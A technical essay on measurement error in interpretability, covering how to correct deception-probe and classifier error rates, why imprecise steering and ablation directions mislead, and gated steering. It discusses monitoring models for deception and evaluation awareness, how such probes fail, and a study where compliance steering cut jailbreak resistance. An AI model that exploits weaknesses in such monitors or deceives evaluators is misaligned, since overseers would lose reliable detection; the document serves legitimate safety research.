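A validation sample from a different population can undo most of the benefit of regression calibration. *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction* (2026) derives the remaining bias. By its result, with a single predictor and classical error of the same size in both populations, the corrected slope equals the true slope times the reliability in the main data, divided by the reliability in the validation sample. In the running example, the reliability λ is 0.90 in a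 balanced test set and 0.26 in live traffic where 1% of answers are deceptive. An analyst who calibrated on the test set would recover only 0.26/0.90, or 29%, of the true slope in live traffic.

The error variance often carries over between populations better than the reliability does. In the running example, the error variance is 1 in both populations, and the scores in live traffic have a total variance of 1.36. The analyst can therefore calculate the reliability for live traffic as (1.36 − 1)/1.36, or 0.26, without labeling any of that traffic.

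### SIMEX

SIMEX (simulation-extrapolation) needs only the variance of the error, which can be estimated from repeated measurements. The analyst adds increasing amounts of artificial noise to the scores, records how the estimate changes, and extrapolates back to the value it would have with no error. If the added noise has s times the variance of the original error U, the total error variance is (1 + s)·var(U), which is zero at s = −1.

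If the true slope is 2 and the reliability is 0.8, the estimated slope is 1.60 with the original noise, 1.33 at s = 1 and 1.14 at s = 2. A quadratic through these three points gives 1.94 at s = −1, which is 97% of the true slope. The same procedure recovers 75% of the true slope at a reliability of 0.5 and only 44% at 0.26, because the true curve bends too sharply for a quadratic to approximate well.

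SIMEX was the most accurate correction overall in a test by Sedki, Perperoglou and colleagues (2026), *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling*, although the researchers had expected it to come last. One team generated 1,500 datasets from five curves, with reliabilities of about 0.5 or 0.67, and hid the true curves from the teams that applied the corrections. Regression calibration did about as well as SIMEX when the relationship was a straight line, but on a J-shaped curve its mean squared error was roughly 15 times that of SIMEX when both used the same kind of spline. All the datasets had classical error and only one predictor, so the ranking might change in more complicated analyses.

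In *What Makes a Good Response?*, Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026) also used SIMEX on a language model's scores. They had GPT-5.4 rate 16,940 interview responses and found that clarity did not predict how much a response contributed to a study's findings. To check whether noisy ratings had hidden an effect, they ran SIMEX with reliabilities based on a measure of agreement between raters, and clarity still had no significant effect. This suggests that random noise was not hiding one. But GPT-5.4 had rated both clarity and contribution, so its errors in the two could be related, and SIMEX can't correct for related errors because the noise it adds is independent.

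### When errors depend on the outcome

Regression calibration and SIMEX both assume that the errors are unrelated to the outcome. TeBlunthuis and colleagues, whose simulated classifier reversed the sign of a slope, tested a remedy that drops this assumption. It requires trusted labels for part of the data, and it models how the classifier's errors depend on everything else. For an unlabelled answer with classifier output W, outcome Y and other predictors Z, the likelihood adds up both possible values of the concept, x = 0 and x = 1:

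Σ P(Y | x, Z) · P(W | x, Y, Z) · P(x | Z).

For a labelled answer, only the term with the true x remains. The first factor is the relationship under study, the second describes the classifier's errors, and the third is how common the concept is. Because the second factor includes Y, a deception probe that wrongly flags more of the answers that draw complaints no longer necessarily biases the result. Software finds the values that make all the data most probable.

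The researchers tested this method in four situations. The classifier measured either a predictor or the outcome, and its errors were either random or related to another variable. They used 1,000 to 10,000 observations, of which 100 to 400 had labels. Only their method gave estimates centred on the true slopes in all four situations. A version of regression calibration worked for a predictor with random errors, but it was nearly as bad as no correction when the errors depended on the outcome and labels were few. Multiple imputation, which fills in the missing labels many times at random, worked for both kinds of error in a predictor but not when the classifier measured the outcome.

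The method's error model must include every variable that affects the errors, and the labels must be correct. When the errors were related to other variables, unlabelled data added less precision than one might expect. TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore advise researchers to analyse the labelled sample alone first, and to use a classifier only if that sample isn't enough to answer the question. Researchers can also use the labels to check whether the errors are differential, meaning that Y still helps to predict the flag among answers with the same true label and the same other predictors.

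### What the corrections can't repair

These methods correct averages and relationships, but they don't make any single flag more trustworthy. In the example with 1.5% flagged, the correction implies that about 506 of the 1,500 flags are right. It doesn't identify which ones, so it doesn't help an operator decide whether to block a particular answer.

The error rates must also describe the traffic the analyst is measuring, weighted the same way. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) estimates how much of what users see on a platform breaks its rules, so a post with a million views counts far more than one with ten. If the labeller makes more mistakes on widely viewed posts, error rates from an unweighted sample give the wrong correction. Similarly, an operator who wants the share of computing time spent on deceptive tasks needs error rates weighted by each task's computing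 time.

No correction changes what a probe measures. If a probe meant to detect evaluation awareness actually detects a multiple-choice layout, its scores may still be very consistent. Its reliability would then be high, and Spearman's formula would leave its correlations with other variables almost unchanged. Prediction-powered inference would still estimate the share of evaluation-aware answers correctly, because the trusted labels define what is being estimated, but the probe would add little or no information to those labels. The method fails if the labels themselves are wrong, for example if a judge marks evasive answers as deceptive.

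## What happens when a model is steered along an imprecise direction?

If a steering vector is 60 degrees off the true direction, only half of its push is along that direction. Doubling the strength makes up for this, but the unwanted push is then 1.7 times as large as the intended one. The same vector could still have a near-perfect AUROC as a probe, so a good detection score doesn't rule out this error.

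### The useful part and the stray part

Let v be the true direction and w the estimated one, both of length one, with an angle θ between them. We can split w into a part along v and a part at right angles to it:

w = cosθ·v + sinθ·n,

where n is a unit vector perpendicular to v. Adding a·w to an activation pushes it by a·cosθ along the true direction and by a·sinθ along n. To restore the full push a along v, the operator has to multiply the strength by 1/cosθ, which raises the stray push to a·tanθ.

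For a mean difference, tanθ is the length of the sampling error divided by the length of the true difference. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples, so halving the stray push takes four times as many examples. If an operator adds the raw mean difference, Δ + e, without rescaling it, the model gets the full intended push, Δ, plus the stray push, e.

The side effects of steering along an imprecise direction depend on where the error points. Sampling error tilts the direction randomly, which weakens the effect on the intended feature. Making up for a 60-degree error takes twice the steering strength. For small pushes, the change in a model's predictions on unrelated text grows with about the square of the strength, so doubling the strength quadruples this side effect if all directions are equally disruptive. A systematic error tilts the direction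 towards some other feature, such as evasiveness, and steers that feature too.

### What ablation leaves behind

Ablation removes only the component of the activations along w. The difference between the class centres, Δ, has a component of length |Δ|cosθ along w, so ablation leaves a difference of length |Δ|sinθ. When θ is 60 degrees, that is 87% of the original. In the running example, the separation would fall only from 6 to 5.2, and a new probe could still reach an AUROC of 0.9999.

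If the behaviour depends on the activation's component along v, ablating w removes only cos²θ of the concept's influence, because w captures only cosθ of the difference and only cosθ of that lies along v. At 60 degrees, that is 25%. The operator can't compensate by increasing the strength, since ablation already removes everything along w. Sadeghi and Becker mention methods that instead remove several directions, or the whole subspace that linear classifiers use.

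| Training examples per class | Strength needed for the full intended push | Stray push, relative to the intended one | Concept's influence removed by ablation | AUROC of the best new probe after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 times | 4.8 | 4% | 0.99998 |
| 100 | 1.8 times | 1.5 | 31% | 0.9998 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 times | 0.5 | 81% | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 times | 0.15 | 98% | 0.74 |

The table applies these formulas to the running example. With 10,000 examples per class, ablation removes nearly all of the concept's influence on behaviour, but a new probe can still partly read the concept. So even if a probe still works after ablation, the ablation may have changed the behaviour.

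### Where the linear rule breaks

These formulas assume that behaviour changes in proportion to the push along v and isn't affected by the push along n. Sadeghi and Becker tested a version of this rule on three models and two concepts, treating the mean difference as the true direction. They compared 14 directions at the same level of side effect, defined as the average change in next-token predictions on neutral sentences. The rule predicts each direction's effect from its cosine with the mean difference and the steering strength that produces that level of side effect.

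The predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 to 1.00, but the predicted sizes were sometimes wrong. For sentiment, one direction steered Llama 1.29 times and Qwen 1.51 times as strongly as the mean difference did, while the rule predicted 1.12 and 1.19. The part of this direction perpendicular to the mean difference must therefore have changed the behaviour too. For Gemma, the predictions were too low throughout. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Gemma's mean difference that neither detects nor steers the concept, which would make the reference direction itself imprecise.

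The rule was much less accurate in a study that used stronger steering. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, then tried 960 other vectors, each scaled to produce the same amount of side effect. If all directions are equally disruptive, a vector with a cosine of 0.49 to the original should have 49% of its effect. Vectors with about that cosine had 85% of the effect on average, and those with a cosine near 0.30 had 73%. They also built vectors with a chosen cosine to the direction in which the behaviour score rises fastest. Raising that cosine tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20, multiplied the effect by only 2.5.

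One possible reason is that the response had begun to level off. Luo and colleagues allowed a side effect at least 35 times as large as Sadeghi and Becker did, though the two teams measured it somewhat differently. The detailed results also come from one behaviour at one layer of one model. But if effects often level off like this, a large steering effect is poor evidence that a direction is accurate.

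Increasing the steering strength also stops helping at some point. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from talking like a pirate to seeking power. As they increased the strength, the behaviour typically became more pronounced, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while the answers became less coherent and less relevant. An operator with an imprecise vector may reach that peak before the component in the intended direction is large enough. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could be used at greater strengths, as we would expect if more data shrinks the component that points in other directions.

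Adding the same steering vector can also have opposite effects on different inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) tested mean-difference vectors on multiple-choice questions from 40 datasets. For each question, the researchers varied the steering strength and fitted a line to the model's preference for the target answer. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, so steering reduced the preference it was meant to increase. In some datasets, much of the variation in steering's effect depended on whether the target answer was option A or option B, even though the training data was balanced between the two.

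A push in an unintended direction could cause such reversals if it helps on some questions and hurts on others. The reversals could also occur because the behaviour has no single direction in the model, which Tan and colleagues suggest as one explanation for behaviours they could not steer at all.

### A weak effect may come from a poor direction

Researchers often steer or ablate a direction to test whether a model uses a concept. If the direction is imprecise, behaviour may barely change even when the model does use the concept, and researchers may wrongly conclude that it doesn't. With ten training examples per class in the running example, ablation would remove only 4% of the concept's influence. If the concept were the sole cause of a behaviour that occurs in 20% of answers, the rate would fall by less than one percentage point, which most experiments would not detect.

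Aamir and Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked models trivia questions, objected when the answers were correct, and recorded whether the model flipped to a wrong answer or held firm. For each question that produced both outcomes, they took the difference between the average activations for flips and for holds, then averaged these differences over questions. They ablated the resulting direction in three models and tested those models on other questions.

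| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in flip rate after ablation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Of the three directions, only the one with the highest AUROC had a clear effect, reducing flips from 17.8% to 13.0%. All three had separated flips from holds better than chance, so Aamir and Adil conclude that a probe's quality, rather than its statistical significance, predicts whether its direction has a causal effect.

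Comparing three models can't establish this, because they differ in size and training as well as in AUROC. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B also includes a fall of 4.8 points, so its direction may have had the same effect. The interval for Llama excludes such a fall, but 13% of Llama's answers degenerated into repetition, both with and without ablation.

We can roughly estimate how much of the pattern the angle could explain. Suppose the true directions separate flips from holds equally well in all three models, so the AUROCs differ only because of the angles. The AUROC formula then gives cosines in the ratio 0.44 to 0.72 to 1. Since the effect of ablation depends on the squared cosine, the 27% relative reduction in Qwen2.5-7B implies falls of 1.3 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3.0 points in Llama. The implied fall is well inside the measured interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B but just outside it for Llama.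 Imprecision could therefore explain the result for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but probably not all of the result for Llama.

A cleaner experiment would use only one model. Researchers could re-estimate the direction in Qwen2.5-7B from fewer and fewer questions and check whether the effect of ablation shrinks with the squared cosine.

### Can the training data predict how well steering works?

Braun examined the activations used to build steering vectors for signs that steering would be unreliable. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose training pairs had activation differences pointing in nearly the same direction as the average difference. It was also more reliable when the vector separated the two classes well.

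Disagreement among pairs increases the sampling error, but this error probably isn't the main reason for these results, because most of Braun's directions were stable at 150 pairs. Braun's explanation is that some behaviours don't correspond to any single direction, and more data would not help with those.

Braun trained steering vectors with different kinds of prompts. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, so a low cosine similarity between two vectors doesn't show that either one steers badly.

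Bas and Novak, by contrast, found no relationship between separation and steering success across their 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.045). The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the measures differ. Braun's measure of separation accounts for the spread of the activations, while Bas and Novak describe theirs in one passage as a raw difference between average activations and in another as a difference in trait scores. A raw difference can be large because the concept is distinct, because activations are large in general, or because sampling error has lengthened the vector. Bas and Novak also measured success by the average level of the trait under steering, which can be high for a trait that the model shows without steering.

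### Random and sign-flipped controls

To show that an effect comes from the intended concept, researchers usually compare the steering vector with random vectors of the same length. Luo and colleagues used random vectors that were almost perpendicular to the steering vector, with cosines centered on zero and a standard deviation of 0.014. When the side effects were equal, these vectors still produced 26.5% of the steering vector's effect on average. None of the 320 random vectors matched the steering vector, but this shows only that it has a larger effect than nearly perpendicular directions. A steering vector 60 degrees away from the intended concept's direction could pass the same test.

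A stricter control uses the same training pairs but randomizes their labels. For each pair, the researcher flips a coin to decide whether to reverse the sign of the activation difference, then averages the differences as before. The resulting vector still reflects the topics and wording of the texts, but the concept should cancel out.

In practice, much of the concept can remain. If every difference lay exactly along one line, reversing some of them at random would always give a vector on that same line, pointing forwards or backwards. Luo and colleagues show that the cosine between a sign-flipped vector and the original has a standard deviation of about

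A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(|dᵢ|),

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the original vector scaled to length one, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more doesn't help. In their main test, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation 0.58. A quarter of the sign-flipped vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original.

Four of the 320 sign-flipped vectors had a larger effect than the original vector, which was enough for the original to fail the test the researchers had set in advance. All four were close copies of the original, with cosines above 0.80. Luo and colleagues don't consider the test invalid, but they recommend publishing the controls' cosines alongside the result. A is also high when training pairs agree, which is when Braun found steering most reliable, so this control may be least informative for the concepts that steer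 best.

Neither control tests whether the vector encodes a related concept. Luo and colleagues checked this for their anti-sycophancy vectors with 64 facts, each presented once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. They tested two models and scored the answers in two ways. When the user was wrong, steering raised the correct answer's score in all four combinations of model and scoring method. When the user was right, it lowered that score in three of the four, which suggests that the vector made the model oppose the user regardless of the facts.

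### Measuring side effects

Testing for side effects on neutral text would miss a problem like this. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé therefore divide side effects into three groups: changes in general abilities, changes in behaviour closely related to the target, and changes in that related behaviour on unusual or adversarial inputs.

They applied this to overrefusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They used five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The related behaviour was refusing harmful requests, which the training data or the method was meant to preserve. The adversarial inputs were the same kind of harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt in front.

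Steering Llama-3.1-8B along the mean difference raised its compliance with harmless requests in one test set from 84% to 92%. Its safety score fell only slightly on plain harmful requests, from 0.97 to 0.93, but fell from 0.55 to 0.27 on jailbreaks. The jailbreak score fell by 0.05 to 0.30 in all 20 combinations of model and method, while general abilities mostly held up.

Goyal and Daumé found that harmful requests with a jailbreak had activations close to those of harmless requests. Steering towards compliance could therefore affect both, even along a perfectly estimated direction. More training examples would reduce random error in the direction but not this overlap.

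### Steering only when a probe raises a flag

One way to limit side effects is to steer only the inputs that a probe flags. Let π be the share of inputs on which steering helps, b its average benefit on those inputs, and c its average harm on the rest. Steering everything gives a net benefit of πb − (1 − π)c. With a probe as the gate, the net benefit is

TPR·πb − FPR·(1 − π)c.

The gate keeps a fraction of steering's benefit equal to its true-positive rate and a fraction of the harm equal to its false-positive rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are deceptive, and steering corrects 40% of the deceptive answers but spoils 5% of the honest ones. Steering every answer would correct 40 and spoil 495. Steering only the answers flagged by a gate with a 90% true-positive rate and a 10% false-positive rate would correct 36 and spoil about 50.

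This assumes that steering affects flagged and unflagged inputs of the same kind equally, but Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that it doesn't. They gave three models 4,000 factual questions from PopQA and allowed the answer "I don't know". To turn wrong answers into abstentions, they then steered along the mean difference between questions that a model had failed to answer correctly in any of six attempts and questions that it had answered correctly at least once.

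Steering worked mainly on uncertain errors, where the model gave varying wrong answers. Abstentions on these rose by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 2 to 5 points on errors the model repeated consistently. Random vectors with the same side effect raised abstentions on uncertain errors by only 1 to 9 points. The researchers then steered the model only on questions that a probe flagged, with a threshold meant to flag about 10% of the questions the model had answered correctly.

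| Model | Uncertain errors turned into abstentions, steering everything | With the gate | Correct answers lost, steering everything | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.4 points | 28.9 points | 63 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.1 points | 25.2 points | 14 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.3 points | 17.4 points | 5 | 4 |

With the gate in place, 33% of the harm remained in Llama, 29% in Qwen and 80% in Gemma, although the counts for Qwen and Gemma are very small. If false flags had been unrelated to the effect of steering, about 10% would have remained. A likely reason for the difference is that the probe wrongly flags questions on which the model is already close to abstaining, and steering changes those answers most easily. In the example with 10,000 answers, if 30% of the harm remained instead of 10%, gated steering would spoil about 150 honest answers instead of 50. An operator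 therefore has to measure the harm with the gate in place, because it can't be calculated from the probe's error rates.

Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance that a successful gate must keep at least 80% of the benefit and at most half of the harm. Only Qwen's probe gate met both criteria. A gate based on the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer passed in Llama but failed in the other two models, so a probe isn't always the better basis for a gate.

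An alternative to a gate is to steer every input less strongly. At a strength that lost as many correct answers as the probe gate did, ungated steering turned 24.9% of uncertain errors into abstentions in Llama, 12.2% in Qwen and 15.0% in Gemma. The gate turned a larger share into abstentions in all three models, and twice as large a share in Qwen.

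## Is the direction that detects a concept best also the one that steers it best?

The direction that detects a concept best is usually not the one that steers it best, even with unlimited training data. The best detector tilts away from the difference in mean activations between examples with and without the concept, because this cancels variation unrelated to the concept. Adding that direction to a model's activations also changes them in ways that the concept does not.

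### A detector that cancels noise

Suppose activations have two coordinates. Deception raises the first by 3 and does not change the second. Formality varies among both deceptive and non-deceptive texts, and each standard deviation increase in formality raises the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 1. The first coordinate also has independent noise with variance 1.

The mean difference is (3, 0), so it uses only the first coordinate. Within each class that coordinate has a variance of 5, of which 4 comes from formality. The separation is 3/√5, or 1.34, and the AUROC is 0.83. The second coordinate contains no information about deception, but it measures formality exactly, so a probe can use it to subtract formality from the first:

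score = h₁ − 2h₂.

This leaves only deception and the independent noise. The separation rises to 3 and the AUROC to 0.98. The weights (1, −2) are the discriminant direction, and no linear probe does better.

Scaled to length one, the discriminant is (0.45, −0.89), 63 degrees from the mean difference. If the model's behaviour depends only on the first coordinate, steering along the discriminant has 45% of the effect of steering along the mean difference at the same strength. Most of the change is in the formality coordinate instead. Ablating the discriminant removes only 20% of deception's influence, and a new probe could still reach an AUROC of 0.78. Both directions are exact, so estimation error doesn't cause any of this.

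However, the result depends on how later layers use the activation. If they also compute h₁ − 2h₂, the discriminant would be the better steering vector, because a push of strength a along it raises that quantity by 2.2a, compared with a for the same push along the mean difference.

We can write down the best direction for small pushes. Let r be the direction in which the behaviour rises fastest, and let F be a matrix that describes how much a push in each direction disturbs the model's predictions on unrelated text. A push a·w changes the behaviour by a(r·w) and has a side effect of about a²(w·Fw). For a given side effect, the effect is largest when w is proportional to

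F⁻¹r.

This formula contains neither the class averages nor the within-class covariance. The mean difference steers well only if it happens to be close to F⁻¹r, which researchers have to test by experiment.

### Haufe's identity

A simple calculation turns the discriminant back into the mean difference. Let C be the covariance of the activations across both classes together. With Δ the mean difference, Σ the within-class covariance, π the share of positive examples and s the discriminant's separation, multiplying the discriminant w = Σ⁻¹Δ by C gives

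Cw = (1 + π(1 − π)s²)Δ.

The factor in front of Δ is just a number, so the result points along the mean difference. In the example with balanced classes, w is (3, −6). The two coordinates have total variances of 7.25 and 1 and a covariance of 2, so

Cw = (7.25·3 − 2·6, 2·3 − 1·6) = (9.75, 0).

Each entry of Cw is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. The second coordinate has the larger weight in the probe but zero covariance with the probe's score, because the probe uses it only to cancel noise.

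*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) made this distinction for recordings of brain activity. Researchers now call the weights a filter and the covariances a pattern. In one of the paper's examples, a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where a function originates. A filter could mislead the surgeon because it can give a large weight to a place that has no part in the function. Brain researchers still convert filters to patterns for this reason, as in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

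The identity is exact only for the true discriminant. If we add a constant k to the diagonal of Σ, which is necessary when there are few examples, Cw also contains the term −kw, so some of the tilt remains. The conversion can't remove a confounder that is already in the mean difference. The conversion is most useful to an engineer who has a trained probe but not its labelled data, and who can still estimate C from unlabelled activations.

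### Tests where the true direction is known

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the distinction to concept directions in image classifiers. For a yes-or-no concept, their pattern-based vector is the mean difference. They compared it with the weights of linear classifiers in settings where they could add or remove the concept themselves, for example by printing a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. This let them calculate the true direction for each image by subtracting the activation without the concept from the activation with it.

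In the network VGG16, the pattern was closer than the filter to the true direction at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets, but the filter separated the classes better. The first result is expected because, if the two groups of images are otherwise alike, the mean difference estimates the average of the displacements that define the true direction.

Their attempt to correct the classifiers is a more independent test. They trained classifiers to rely on the timestamp as a shortcut, then retrained them with a penalty for sensitivity along the estimated direction. In VGG16, the timestamp region accounted for 62% of the evidence behind the predictions before the correction. Using the pattern reduced this to 26%, while none of the four kinds of filter reduced it below 54%. The share fell much less in the other two networks, from 30% to 28% and from 55% to 52%. Pahde and colleagues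 still recommend filters for detecting whether a concept is present.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, where they trained a bird classifier not to rely on the background of its photographs. The mean difference worked better than the probes they tested. They estimated it from 64 birds, each shown on both land and water, so that subtracting one background's activations from the other's cancelled out the bird itself. They say the mean difference gives the direction in which a concept changes activations, provided that direction is fixed and other factors are controlled.

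### A range of directions between the two ends

These studies compared a few fixed directions. Sadeghi and Becker instead varied the constant k in (Σ + kI)⁻¹Δ to move gradually from a discriminant to the mean difference. They compared the resulting 14 directions, mentioned in the previous section, on truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with side effects held equal.

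Detection was best when k was about equal to the average within-class variance per dimension. The AUROC there was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was strongest when k was 10 to 316 times as large. The table gives the steering effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect.

| Concept | Model | k equal to the average variance | k 10 times as large | k 100 times as large |
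|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

They repeated the comparison at ten layers per model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. The two ranges partly overlapped in four of these 59. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference didn't increase truthfulness. The 60 combinations come from only three models and two concepts, so they aren't independent tests.

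The exact direction that steers best is much less certain. When an intermediate direction for sentiment was chosen on one part of the test data and tested on the other, it had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference. But the passages given to the probe were longer than the prompts used for steering. When both used the same text, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect by two thirds. The direction at k equal to the average variance then steered 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference. An operator can therefore expect the best steering direction to be closer to the mean difference than the best probe is, but can't assume it is the mean difference.

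Estimation error could explain part of the gap. Unlike the mean difference, the discriminant depends on the covariance, which Sadeghi and Becker had to estimate from fewer examples than dimensions. Comparing discriminants fitted to separate halves of the data would show how much of the discriminant's tilt away from the mean difference is reproducible.

Detection and steering also differ when a direction is transferred from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the three models' activations on neutral text. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own above-chance AUROC, while a transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. The probes did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. The maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the loss.

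### Directions that steer backwards

The mean difference can fail too. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found mean differences that detect a concept well but suppress it when added to the activations. They used the outputs of single attention heads instead of whole layers, in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They tested truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction).

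For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, they separately steered every head whose mean difference had an AUROC of at least 0.85 (0.80 for truthfulness), using more than 40 strengths. They kept the three heads with the strongest reversed effects and the three with the strongest normal ones, and measured them again on new questions. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, yet adding more of it made the model favour the wealth-seeking answers less.

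Tan and colleagues found reversals on some inputs, but these vectors reverse the average effect. The reason is unknown, but a head might detect a concept and also help suppress it, so that strengthening its signal strengthens the suppression. Because the cases were chosen for being extreme, they show that such heads exist in every combination tested, but not how common they are. Retesting used the same vectors, so it doesn't rule out sampling error in them. Estimating the vectors again from other training questions would show whether the reversals persist.

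Torop and colleagues also devised a way to identify reversed vectors without generating text. They steer one head while the model reads a question, and record how the scores of later heads that also detect the concept change. They divide each later head's average change by the normal spread of its scores, then calculate the slope of the result against steering strength. If the average slope across these heads is negative, they classify the vector as reversed. Among the 90 selected vectors, the average slope distinguished reversed from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.91, and its sign alone classified 81% correctly. At one steering strength, the measurement took two to four seconds, while generating answers took one and a half to three minutes.

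They then applied this to inference-time intervention, an established method that steers the heads with the highest AUROCs together. Reversing the sign wherever the slope was negative improved the result in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. The three failures were all in Qwen. When the aim was to make Gemma's answers less truthful, the standard method instead raised the truthfulness score from 0.71 without steering to 0.75. Correcting the signs lowered it to 0.65.

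### Concepts that a model represents but may not use

A concept can also be readable at a layer without affecting the behaviour under study. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens CVs, which may represent an applicant's gender without using it to make a decision. A probe for gender would then work well, but steering along the true gender direction should leave the decision unchanged.

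Several studies have found concepts that probes can read but steering can't control. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tested Gemma for a human bias in risk-taking after earlier gains and losses. A linear probe could read the relevant information, but steering failed to control the behaviour. The paper treats behavioural sensitivity, readability and causal control as separate standards of evidence. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tried 29 configurations of five types of method on failures in medical reasoning. It attributes the gap between reading and steering to overlap between the failure's direction and the computation that the task needs. If so, steering fails here because it damages performance on the task, and the model may well use the direction.

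In the secret-bit game, Jayabahu steered along a direction that read the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000. Pushes of up to 8.6% of a typical activation's length had no consistent effect on how often the model told rivals the truth. This is weak evidence that the direction can't steer the model, because the pushes were small. The model also never told rivals the truth without steering, so the experiment could only have detected an increase.

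*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of how well a concept's classes separate correlate consistently with steering success across model families, even after controlling for major confounders, which agrees with Braun's results. A well-separated concept is therefore a better candidate for steering, even though its best detector may be the wrong vector to steer with.

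Another approach is to check whether the model's output layer can decode the concept from activations at the layer to be steered. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), this measure had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in five models. But in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), vectors meant to make a model perform a task worked even though the output layer couldn't decode the answer at the steered layer. Steering may therefore still work when this measure is low, although a high value is encouraging.

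### How much of a weak effect can measurement error explain?

As we saw in the previous section, random error multiplies the effect of steering by cosθ and that of ablation by cos²θ. In the running example, steering would lose 90% of its effect if the direction were estimated from only two or three examples per class, whereas ablation loses that much even with 25 per class. Real activations are usually more favourable. At the cosine of about 0.87 that we estimated for most of Braun's datasets with 100 pairs, steering would lose 13% of its effect and ablation 24%.

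A mean difference estimated from a few hundred examples should therefore lose only a modest part of its steering effect to sampling error. If it has almost no effect, something else is probably wrong. Sampling error can't reverse the effect on average, although it could reverse it for a single vector if the error happens to work strongly against the concept.

A good detector can be tilted so far from the concept's true direction that ablating it leaves most of the concept's influence in place. Sadeghi and Becker's probe-end directions had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. If the mean difference is the true direction, ablating those directions would remove only 6% to 21% of the concept's influence.

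| Reason for a weak steering effect | Directions from separate halves of the data | What should restore the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training examples | Disagree | More examples |
| The probe is tilted to cancel noise | Agree | Steering along the mean difference |
| The direction tracks something else | Agree | Training texts that separate the two features |
| The direction works backwards | Agree | Reversing its sign |
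| The model doesn't use the concept at that layer | Agree | Nothing at that layer |

The second column assumes enough data for the halves to agree when the underlying direction is stable. Comparing the halves takes little compute and should come first, because the other checks mean little if the direction is mostly noise. The researcher can then steer along both the probe and the mean difference, using positive and negative coefficients and keeping side effects equal.

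Successful steering doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction. A large enough push along a direction can change behaviour even if that direction normally plays no part in it. Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the activation's existing component along the direction, so a researcher needs both tests to show that a model uses a concept. A null result from ablation isn't conclusive, because the model may hold the same information along other directions or reconstruct it in later layers.

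## How can a concept direction be estimated more accurately?

Penalizing large weights reduces the error from having few training examples, and averaging over prompts reduces the error from any one prompt's wording. Neither removes a bias that all the training texts share, so the right method depends on the source of the error. A method that improves detection may also do little for steering.

### Penalising large weights

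With few examples, chance differences between the classes distort the estimate most along directions in which activations barely vary. Suppose the class averages differ by 1 along one direction, where the within-class variance is 1, and don't differ along a second, perpendicular direction, where the variance is 0.01. With 50 examples per class, the sample averages will typically differ by about 0.02 along the second direction. The linear discriminant divides each difference by the variance along that direction, which gives weights of 1 and 2, so the estimate is 63 degrees off.

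This estimate still detects the concept very well, with a separation of 0.98 instead of 1, because scores vary so little along the second direction. But it is a poor steering vector because most of its push is unrelated to the concept. Adding 0.1 to both variances changes the weights to 0.91 and 0.18 and reduces the angle to 11 degrees.

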